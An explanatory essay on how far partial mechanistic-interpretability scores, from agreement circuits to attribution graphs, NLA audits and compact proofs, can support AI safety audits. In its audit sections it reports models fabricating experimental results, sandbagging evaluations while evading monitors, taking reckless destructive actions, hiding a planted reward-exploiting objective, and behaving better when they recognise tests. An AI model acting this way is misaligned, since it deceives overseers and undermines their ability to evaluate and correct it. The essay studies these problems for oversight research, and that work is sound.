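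Replacing the plural sentence's whole activation with the singular sentence's has no effect on the verb, because the second number is still 0. Now suppose we patch only the diagonal direction, a = (0.71, 0.71). The value along a is 0.71 in the plural sentence and −0.71 in the singular one, so the patch adds −1.41 times a, which subtracts 1 from both numbers. The result is (0, −1), and the preference for "are" falls by 4. We would conclude that the model uses this direction to carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb, although it doesn't do so on either sentence.

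In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended DAS, the method they had helped to develop. As Méloux and colleagues summarise it, one argument in the reply was that the directions DAS finds still let researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side states what it wants from an explanation. In this example, someone who wants to change the verb has succeeded, but someone who wants to know how much of the normal behaviour passes through the direction has not, because the true share is zero.

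Completeness figures describe normal behaviour, so this reply doesn't defend them. Replacing the entire activation as well is a useful check. In the example, replacing the direction has a large effect, but replacing the entire activation has none. The DAS directions for filler-gap dependencies and negative polarity items in CausalGym had two to ten times the effect of the entire activation, so at least part of their effect could arise as it does in the example. The agreement direction in L13 H7 looks much more reliable, because its effect is close to that of the whole head.

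### What a score needs to specify

To compare two scores, we need to know at least five things: what the researchers used as replacement activations, which units they counted, which parts of the model kept running, which sentences they used, and how much each score varied. The first four differ even among the main studies of subject-verb agreement.

| Study | Replacement activations | Units in the circuit | Scope | Test sentences |
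|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Averages | SAE features and error components | Layer 2 onwards | New words in the same four structures |
| Arora and colleagues | Averages | MLP neurons | All MLP layers; attention apparently left running | 40 new pairs per structure |
| Yao and colleagues | Averages for necessity, the counterpart's for sufficiency | One attention head and 18 neurons | One head and the MLPs at two positions | 192 new pairs, plus other structures |
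| Hanna and colleagues | The counterpart's | Connections between heads and MLP stages | Connections throughout the model | "The keys on the cabinet" and similar inputs |

A difference of ten percentage points between two rows of this table could come from how the circuits were tested as easily as from the circuits themselves. Comparing two circuits within one study is more informative, because the researchers can keep everything else the same.

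Researchers need to measure two kinds of variation separately. The first is how much the score differs between sentences, which they could report as a median, the range of the middle half, and the share of sentences on which the circuit alone prefers the wrong verb. Calculating that share doesn't involve dividing by a small number, so it avoids the extreme percentages that Miller and colleagues encountered. The second is how much the circuit and its score change when researchers rerun the whole search on resampled sentences. If every search finds a circuit that scores 80% but the circuits share few connections, each may be a good summary of the behaviour but would be poor evidence that any particular connection is responsible.

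## What do safety audits ask of mechanistic evidence today?

Leading AI companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, reporting the tests they ran and the risks they found. Some of these tests now examine the model's activations. In their grammar study, Yao and colleagues wanted to know how much of one choice their circuit accounts for, whereas an auditor wants to know whether the model does anything harmful. Internal evidence can suggest what to test next, help detect a kind of behaviour the auditor already knows about, or support a claim that some behaviour is absent. These uses require very different amounts of explanation.

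### Assessments based mainly on behaviour

*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes the company's automated behavioural audit as its most comprehensive alignment test. The audit puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios and scores its behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released earlier that month, two investigator models each worked through about 2,100 scenarios, for a total of roughly 4,100 investigations.

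The resulting risk ratings are in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) as "low". Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" in August. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. The rating therefore changed because of behaviour rather than a discovery about the model's internals.

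OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also relies on behavioural evidence. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. The model writes this text itself and can leave things out, although reading it is sometimes described as looking inside the model. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. The overview cites no evidence from activations, but OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing techniques that don't depend on the chain of thought.

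Outside evaluators may have less access to a model than its developer does. METR (2026), an independent organisation, tested Opus 5.5 through an API over ten business days to investigate whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's own AI research. METR says its summary doesn't assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. An ordinary API returns only text, so its users can't ablate or patch the model's internals.

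### Translating activations into words

The white-box analysis of Mythos 5.1 uses a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two language models. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Anthropic trains them together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, so a description that leaves out too much scores badly.

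This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. The two models could in principle come to use a phrase that helps with reconstruction but means something else to a human reader. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training, which is some reassurance. But even a perfect reconstruction would show only that the text preserves what is in the activation, not how much the activation influences the model's behaviour, which is what necessity and sufficiency measure.

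Anthropic had a Claude model use the NLA to investigate transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Claude looked for places where the audited model's internal representations differed from what it had written, then grouped the findings into behavioural patterns, which people reviewed. The card lists ten patterns, including leaving out a caveat the model considers important and recognising an evaluation without mentioning it.

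In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and said of its two versions, "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It had no tools for running code, so a reader could tell from the transcript alone that the claim was false. The NLA's description of the activations at those words included the phrase "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". This is evidence that the model represented the claim as false while writing it, which would make it more than an honest mistake.

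Another case is harder to check. During a long emotional support conversation, in which the model behaved well, the descriptions repeatedly referred to a graded exercise, though nobody had mentioned grading. The only support in the transcript comes much later, in a brief passage of the model's visible reasoning about whether the conversation was a roleplay or a consistency test.

Anthropic concludes that none of the patterns indicates a significant misalignment concern. The analysis, under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", is meant to check whether a model that hides its intentions could have fooled the behavioural tests. In that section of the card, Anthropic does not report what share of any behaviour the internal evidence explains. Readers also cannot estimate how common the patterns are in ordinary use, because most of the transcripts were selected for looking suspicious.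 All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, not the final version.

Another worry is that Claude models are used to interpret and assess other Claude models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an online critique of an earlier assessment, argues that agreement between evaluators from the same model family may reflect shared assumptions. The worry extends to the NLA, because both of its language models begin as copies of the model under study. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for a related problem, favouritism, and found that it scored bad behaviour 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had produced it. This small difference does not rule out shared blind spots, which two models could have without favouring each other.

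Other Anthropic assessments also use internal evidence to interpret behaviour that testers had already seen. The card for Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. The online summary *White-Box Interpretability* reports that researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the earlier Claude Mythos Preview and found features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". Features from one layer can show what the model represents there, but not all the steps between the prompt and the action.

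### An audit with a planted objective

It is difficult to judge how much such evidence helps when nobody knows what is really inside the model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by planting the thing to be found. (Marks also led the study of feature circuits for agreement.)

The researchers trained a Claude model on invented documents about reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed flaws in these scores, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. It also began to exploit flaws that were described in the documents but not included in this second round of training. This suggested that it had acquired a general objective of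 doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, rather than a set of separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth had only API access and no training data, and did not find it.

The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The autoencoders helped them connect odd behaviour to its source in the training data. If a feature is active while the model adds chocolate to a recipe that doesn't need it, an auditor can look for training documents that activate the same feature. Some of those documents describe the supposed flaws in reward models, and the auditor can learn the model's objective by reading them. The teams didn't need to trace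 a circuit from the recipe request to the word "chocolate", or to know what share of the model's preference the feature accounted for.

The exercise doesn't show that the autoencoders were essential. An auditor might have found the same documents with a text search. The teams with access to the model's internals also had the training data, so comparing them with the fourth team can't separate the effects of the two advantages. The planted objective was also unusually easy to recognise once found, because the training data described it in plain English. An objective that emerged by accident might leave no documents describing it.

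The result is also weak evidence of how well auditors can establish that a model has no hidden objective, because all four teams examined a model that had one. To measure how often a search that finds nothing is right or wrong, a study would need to include models without hidden objectives and many models whose hidden objectives vary in how hard they are to find.

### How much does circuit tracing cover?

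Anthropic has also tried to trace complete routes through its production models, using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a replacement for the model's MLP stages, made of features that a person may be able to interpret. For a single prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the words of the prompt affect the active features, and how those features affect one another and the next word.

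The largest replacement predicted the same next word as the original model only about half of the time. To make a graph match the original on a particular prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, like the error components in the feature circuits for agreement. They also copy the original model's attention weights, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. Because the graph matches the original's output by construction, its accuracy at predicting the next word doesn't measure how much it explains.

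Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of the graph depends on errors. One measure is called a completeness score, but it differs from the one used for grammar circuits, and here a high score is good. It is the share of the influence on the graph's nodes that comes from features and input words instead of error nodes, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the output. If errors supplied a fifth of this weighted influence, the score would be 80%. A second measure, the replacement score, is the share of whole routes from the prompt to the output that avoid error nodes. It is stricter, because a route through ten features doesn't count if it also passes through a single error node.

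In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph included features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

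But they report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published examples are the successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is the share of prompts where the investigation succeeded, not the share of the model, or of each answer, that researchers understand. It depends on which prompts they chose and what they found satisfying. It also can't be compared with the sufficiency of the agreement circuit, which is the share of one preference that the circuit reproduces.

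### From finding a lead to ruling something out

A partial explanation is often good enough to suggest what to test, because the auditor will check the lead in some other way. If a feature labelled "security bypass" is active while a model edits a file, she can read the file. If nothing is wrong with it, she has only lost some time. A method that gives insight on one prompt in four can be valuable, provided its leads are better than those she would get by reading transcripts at random.

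Detecting a known behaviour requires a signal that reliably accompanies it, not an explanation of how the behaviour comes about. For example, someone could use one of the plural detectors in Pythia-1B to detect plural nouns without knowing how the model chooses a verb. The detector's usefulness depends on how many cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

Suppose that a model fabricates a test result in one of every 1,000 replies, and that a detector catches 90% of these cases but also flags 1% of honest replies. In 100,000 replies, it would catch 90 of the 100 fabrications and flag 999 of the 99,900 honest replies, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. Whether that is useful depends on how easily someone can check an alarm. To measure these rates, researchers need replies that they already know to be honest or fabricated, so the measurement works better for familiar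 kinds of misbehaviour than for new ones.

Showing that a behaviour is absent is much harder, because behavioural tests alone can miss something rare. If a model did something harmful in one of every 10,000 conversations, the probability that 4,100 independent test conversations would all miss it is 0.9999^4100, or about 66%. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could deliberately act only rarely. When asked to take a harmless action 1% of the time, the model never took it in 4,000 attempts unless the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a working procedure for producing one. This makes deliberately rare misbehaviour less of a concern for now, but a behaviour could also be rare because it depends on an unusual prompt.

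Internal evidence could in principle fill this gap, since a mechanism might be visible in the weights even if no test had triggered it. But the completeness figures for circuits don't measure whether such mechanisms exist. Suppose a model writes secure code unless the prompt mentions a particular company. On 1,000 prompts that don't mention it, the mechanism for that exception does nothing, so a circuit that omits it can have a faithfulness of 100%. To rule out the exception, an auditor would need to know what every unexplained part of the model could do on untested prompts.

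### How developers argue for absence

Developers can argue for safety with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Claiming that a system is "acceptably safe" is weaker than claiming that it has no harmful behaviour. A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence.

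Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured this way. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without Anthropic noticing is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, on the particular training processes used, and on the alignment assessment. Each concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion if they are reasonably independent, but less so if they share a weakness. For example, Anthropic could misjudge both earlier models and the current one if they recognised tests and behaved well in them. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

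For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, like the insecure code in the example, Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low, rather than that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. The argument relies partly on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the damage. Anthropic also acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Distinguishing low expected harm from low probability seems right given what the available methods can show.

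### Legal requirements and numerical thresholds

Two sets of rules already influence these documents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, also from 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to define measurable levels of risk, evaluate their models against them, and justify their decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

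Neither text specifies what share of a behaviour a mechanistic explanation must account for. Under the EU code, developers define their own risk levels, mainly by model capabilities. A developer could cite a circuit or an NLA analysis as part of its justification, but the code doesn't set a faithfulness score that would make the evidence sufficient.

Companies have written their own documents to meet these obligations, including Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework* and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI's framework covers models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal use where a model might circumvent oversight. It draws on standards such as ISO 42001, which concerns how an organisation manages its AI systems.

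The thresholds that most affect release decisions concern capabilities. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which Astra has reached, applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers models that could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. A company can test for either capability without knowing the mechanism behind it, because a demonstration is enough to show that the model has it.

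## What confidence threshold could a partial score support?

California's law and the EU code set no pass mark for mechanistic explanations. If a circuit scores 83%, it accounts for 83% of a logit difference. An auditor with that score could be nearly certain of one claim and have almost no evidence for another, so she can't use the score as her level of confidence in a claim.

### Three circuits that score 83%

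Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4 on each of 200 sentences, with a baseline of zero. The three invented circuits below each average 3.32 when run alone, so each has a faithfulness of 83%.

| Circuit | Logit difference | Sentences on which it prefers the correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.32 on all 200 | 200 |
| B | 4 on 166 sentences, 0 on 34 | 166, with no preference on the rest |
| C | 4 on 183 sentences, −4 on 17 | 183 |

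Circuit A makes the correct verb about 28 times as probable as the incorrect one, compared with 55 times for the full model. An auditor could use the circuit to predict the model's choice on every test sentence. She wouldn't know which parts of the model produce the missing 0.68 of logit difference, or whether those parts might behave differently on other sentences.

Circuit B fully explains 83% of the sentences and doesn't explain the rest at all. How much this matters depends on whether she can tell the two groups apart in advance. If all 34 unexplained sentences have an adverb before the verb, she can accept the explanation for sentences without an adverb there. If they have nothing obvious in common, any new sentence could be another exception. If the behaviour were refusing to write malware instead of choosing a verb, something unknown would be responsible for 17% of the refusals, and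 she couldn't say which ones.

Circuit C is wrong on 17 sentences, where it prefers the incorrect verb as strongly as the model prefers the correct one. An average score would not reveal these errors. The 83% sufficiency for Pythia-1B is also an average, over 192 minimal pairs, so it doesn't show whether patching the circuit had most of the full effect on every pair, or the full effect on most pairs and less on the rest.

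Statistical confidence applies to the score itself. If the share recovered varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an invented figure), the 95% confidence interval for an average of 83% over 192 pairs would run from about 80% to 86%. The auditor could then be 95% confident that the average for sentences from that template lies in that range, but she would not know whether the score holds for other kinds of sentence, or whether the circuit's components do what the researchers think they do.

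### A pass mark of 80%

The table applies an illustrative pass mark of 80% to the scores that Yao and colleagues report for their Pythia-1B circuit.

| Sentence type | Pairs | Sufficiency | Verdict | Necessity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 192 | 83% | Pass | 78% | Fail |
| Subject relative clause | 192 | 89% | Pass | 86% | Pass |
| Object relative clause | 192 | 80% | On the line | 76% | Fail |
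| WikiText | 80 | 82% | Pass | 73% | Fail |
| No intervening words | 32 | 78% | Fail | 67% | Fail |
| Prepositional phrase and adverb | 192 | 42% | Fail | Not reported | |

The circuit reaches or exceeds the pass mark for sufficiency on four of the six sentence types, but it passes for necessity on only one of five. A developer who cited only the sufficiency results and a sceptic who cited only the necessity results could therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same experiments.

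The developer can also get higher scores by changing how they are calculated. For prepositional phrases, dividing the necessity score by the score for the circuit's whole scope raises it from 78% to 94%. Sentences like "The guard" fail with a sufficiency score of 78% when the replacement activations come from other sentences with the same template, but score between 85% and 93% when they come from any of the other three templates.

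The choice of test sentences matters as much. The unweighted average of the six sufficiency scores is 76%, which fails, but leaving out the adverb sentences raises it to 82%, which passes. Adding the seven milder variations that Yao and colleagues tested, such as an extra adjective or a new set of nouns, to all six gives an average of 80.3%, so the circuit would pass even though it handles adverbs no better.

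An average that reflected real use would weight each type of sentence by how often it occurs. If ordinary sentences scored 83% and those with an adverb before the verb scored 42%, the average would drop below 80% once more than about 7% of sentences had the adverb. Choosing the right weights requires knowing what text the model will process. The auditor could at least decide on the metric, the test sentences and the method of averaging before anyone calculates a score, and report the score for the worst sentence type next to the average.

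The 80% threshold is also arbitrary. For sufficiency, 50% is a more meaningful boundary, because a patch that scores above it reverses the model's average preference. By that standard, the narrow failure on "The guard" is unimportant and the failure on adverbs is serious.

Even a passing necessity score may be too low. Suppose a model prefers a harmful continuation to a harmless one by a logit difference of 3.48, and an auditor disables a circuit with a necessity of 80%. This leaves a difference of 0.70, so the harmful continuation is still twice as probable as the harmless one. A model that always chooses the more probable continuation would still choose the harmful one. Disabling the circuit would remove the preference entirely only if its necessity were 100%.

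### How many tests would rule out a rare failure?

A safety audit often has to show that failures are rare, which requires counting them. For the agreement circuit, a failure could be a pair on which patching the circuit doesn't reverse the model's choice of verb. Yao and colleagues report averages, not the number of such failures, but suppose there had been none in 192 pairs.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence, since any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures.

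| Independent tests, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 32 | about 9% |
| 80 | about 4% |
| 192 | about 1.6% |
| 4,100 | about 0.07% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million |

A single failure raises the numerator from 3 to about 4.7, so an auditor who found one would need about 4.7 million tests to reach the same one-in-a-million bound. These bounds depend only on the number of tests and failures. Two circuits that reversed the verb on all 192 pairs would therefore both get a bound of 1.6%, even if one recovered 99% of the logit difference on each pair and the other recovered 60%.

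For a small model, the main obstacle is finding three million suitable sentences rather than computing time. Yao and colleagues report that measuring necessity or sufficiency on an evaluation set takes one or two seconds on one graphics processor. At that speed, three million pairs would take between four and nine hours.

### Why template sentences give a weaker guarantee

The 3/n rule requires each test to be an independent draw from the situations in which people will use the model. Template sentences don't meet this requirement.

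Yao and colleagues' prepositional phrase template has 16 subject nouns, six prepositions and 16 intervening nouns. Each noun can be singular or plural, so the template allows at most 6,144 different prompts. A test with three million pairs would repeat each prompt hundreds of times, and the repetitions would add no information. Only 32 prompts like "The guard" exist, and the evaluation set has 32 pairs.

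Sentences that share a noun may also fail together. If the circuit didn't work for "senator", it would probably fail on most sentences about senators. In the worst case, the 192 pairs would amount to only 16 independent tests, one for each noun, and the upper bound would be 17% instead of 1.6%. Yao and colleagues reduce this concern by testing 13 new nouns, on which the circuit has a sufficiency of 82%. But testing more nouns would not have revealed the problem with adverbs, because no sentence in the original template contains one.

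Sentences from real use would be better, but they need a reliable answer key. One of the 80 Wikipedia pairs contrasts "The method and timing of mowing is" with "The methods and timing of mowing are". Two nouns joined by "and" usually take a plural verb, so "are" is arguably correct in both. One doubtful answer in 80 has little effect on an average, but in a test meant to detect one failure in a million, errors at that rate would far outnumber the failures.

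A model may also recognise safety tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 3/n rule would have turned that result into a reassuring bound, but the model had become better at noticing that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. That may not be the rate in ordinary use either, because the intervention worked only partially and could have had side effects. But the change shows that a clean test record is weak evidence about ordinary use when the tests differ systematically from it.

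### Replacing samples with proofs

A proof could avoid the sampling problem by covering every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using transformers much simpler than Pythia-1B, with one layer, one attention head and no MLPs. Each model reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. The researchers trained 151 versions, which averaged 99.92% accuracy.

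They found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

Their proofs use a program that reads a model's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy, together with a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but would be infeasible for a language model, so the researchers used their explanation to avoid most of the computation.

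| Proof | What it relies on | Approximate number of calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The model's separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The full explanation, including how attention grows with a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The explanation makes the proof millions of times shorter, but the proof then guarantees an accuracy much lower than the model's real accuracy, because it has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues use what they call a "pessimal ablation", which sets the unexplained components to whatever values would lower accuracy the most, rather than to their averages.

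Suppose an agreement circuit always contributes at least 3 to the preference for "are", and the other components contributed between 0 and 1 on every tested sentence. The circuit would score very well under average ablation. But if nobody can rule out that the other components contribute −5 on some untested sentence, the guaranteed preference is 3 − 5 = −2, and a proof has to count that sentence as a possible error.

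Small uncertainties can also multiply from one step to the next. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's weight matrices separately, the actual error remained small, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless. If an error could at worst double in each of Pythia-1B's 16 layers, the bound would have to allow for a 65,536-fold increase. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. They suggest future work might replace worst-case guarantees with weaker ones about typical cases.

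An auditor could still use this approach to compare explanations. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds for proofs of the same length, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of a mechanistic explanation, whichever method produced it. The approach is much further from certifying that failures are rare. The cubic proof guarantees only that these tiny models fail on at most about 4.7% of inputs, when they actually fail on 0.08%. A proof also needs a formal definition of failure, which is straightforward for finding the largest of four numbers, harder for English agreement, and harder still for deception.

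### How much understanding is enough?

Researchers disagree about whether to keep pursuing complete explanations or to use partial ones for practical tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, takes the second view. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argues that no current line of research, including interpretability, will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. He suggests "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

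Nanda was responding partly to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the wider argument that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour much more easily than its internal processes. He once accepted this argument but now thinks it overlooks how unreliable the methods for studying those processes are, particularly for proving that something is absent. He asks whether an auditor would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure that she hadn't missed a mechanism for deception.

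A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* replied that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. The unexplained remainder would then be harmless without anyone having to understand it. Another commenter objected that today's methods don't support such a strict sense of "understand", since a sparse autoencoder's features may carry information that their labels leave out. Agreement circuits are also far from 99.9%, since the hand-labelled one recovered only a fifth of the preference.

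Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since given up on near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In a December 2025 post, the team noted that nobody knows how to interpret an approximation error that has shrunk but isn't zero, or how small it would need to be. The team had also expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. It therefore recommends judging methods by their results on tasks that resemble the real goal, such as discovering an objective that other researchers have planted in a model.

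The team cites the Sonnet 4.5 investigation as a case where "partial understanding sufficed". The researchers didn't know how the model recognised tests, but they revealed the problem with a direction found by comparing a single pair of prompts. The team also warns that a method can do well on a practice task for the wrong reasons. A lie detector that reacts only when a model explicitly tells itself to lie could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

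In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the aim of understanding neural networks completely. Gao gives two main reasons. First, a detailed explanation can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is scheming or that it only appears to be. Second, someone who understands why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it will stop working on a new kind of model.

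Gao wants circuits that are "truly necessary and sufficient", and proposes testing them with causal scrubbing or something stronger. Causal scrubbing swaps activations between inputs that are equivalent according to the explanation. For example, if part of the agreement circuit supposedly represents only the subject's number, we should be able to replace its activation on "The keys to the cabinet" with its activation on any other sentence with a plural subject. If the model's performance drops, the explanation has left something out.

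By this standard, the published percentages are scores on fairly easy tests. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones to see any progress. His group has trained new models with very few connections, and it explains some simple behaviours with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. To test such a circuit, the group replaces everything else in the model with averages over all the training text. This is stricter than using averages over the test sentences, which can preserve the position of the subject because the sentences are similar. Gao acknowledges that the test is still weaker than full causal scrubbing and that interpreting models designed for the purpose is different from interpreting existing ones.

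A critical comment on his post argues that complete understanding is unattainable, because answering any question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter had hoped that less rigorous arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because models can compensate for damage and contain components that work against the correct output. Another comment defends the ambitious approach, arguing that developers who rely on a partial signal, especially in training, may teach the model to evade it.

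A score of about 80% would not establish safety under any of these positions. Nanda would ask whether the explanation helps with a realistic task, Gao would want a harder test, and Gross and colleagues would want to know what the explanation lets them prove.

### From grammar to safety

One argument for scepticism about safety explanations is that grammar is an easy behaviour to explain. If a fifth of the preference for grammatical sentences is still unexplained, an auditor should expect larger gaps in an explanation of deception in a leading model.

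Results from much smaller models suggest the same conclusion. *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC argues that fully understanding a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand billions. Its standard is stricter than a circuit score, though, because it expects an explanation to yield an estimate of the model's performance derived from the mechanism itself.

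This is a good reason to distrust any claim to have explained a complex behaviour completely. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the behaviour can be detected, because an audit may need only one reliable signal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls himself a convert to probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, and describes them as boring but effective. He also recommends combining several methods. If behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and a probe misses 30%, the two together would miss only 6% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when the probe catches only models that the tests already catch.

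Some safety-relevant mechanisms may also be simpler to isolate than grammatical ones. Google DeepMind's post gives the example of refusal. If a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing it should make the model comply, and researchers can test this.

But finding a simple direction doesn't show that the explanation is complete. A single direction also carries the agreement signal in L13 H7, yet the circuit built around that head loses much of its control when an adverb comes before the verb. A direction that controls refusal on ordinary requests could fail in the same way on unusual ones. Deception might be even harder to explain, because a model could learn to conceal it, whereas nothing in training rewards concealing the number of a noun.

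To turn a score into a level of confidence, researchers would need to check how often explanations with similar scores make correct predictions in new situations. They could collect many circuits that score between 80% and 85%, use each to predict how the model will behave on an unfamiliar type of sentence, and count how many predictions succeed. If 70% did, a new circuit with a similar score would justify roughly 70% confidence in a prediction of that kind. In the Pythia-1B study, Yao and colleagues tried their circuit on 12 sets of sentences that differed from the original template, and patching it reversed the average preference on 11 of them. These sets are much too narrow a sample to set a threshold for safety audits, because several are close variations on one another and all of them test the same circuit.
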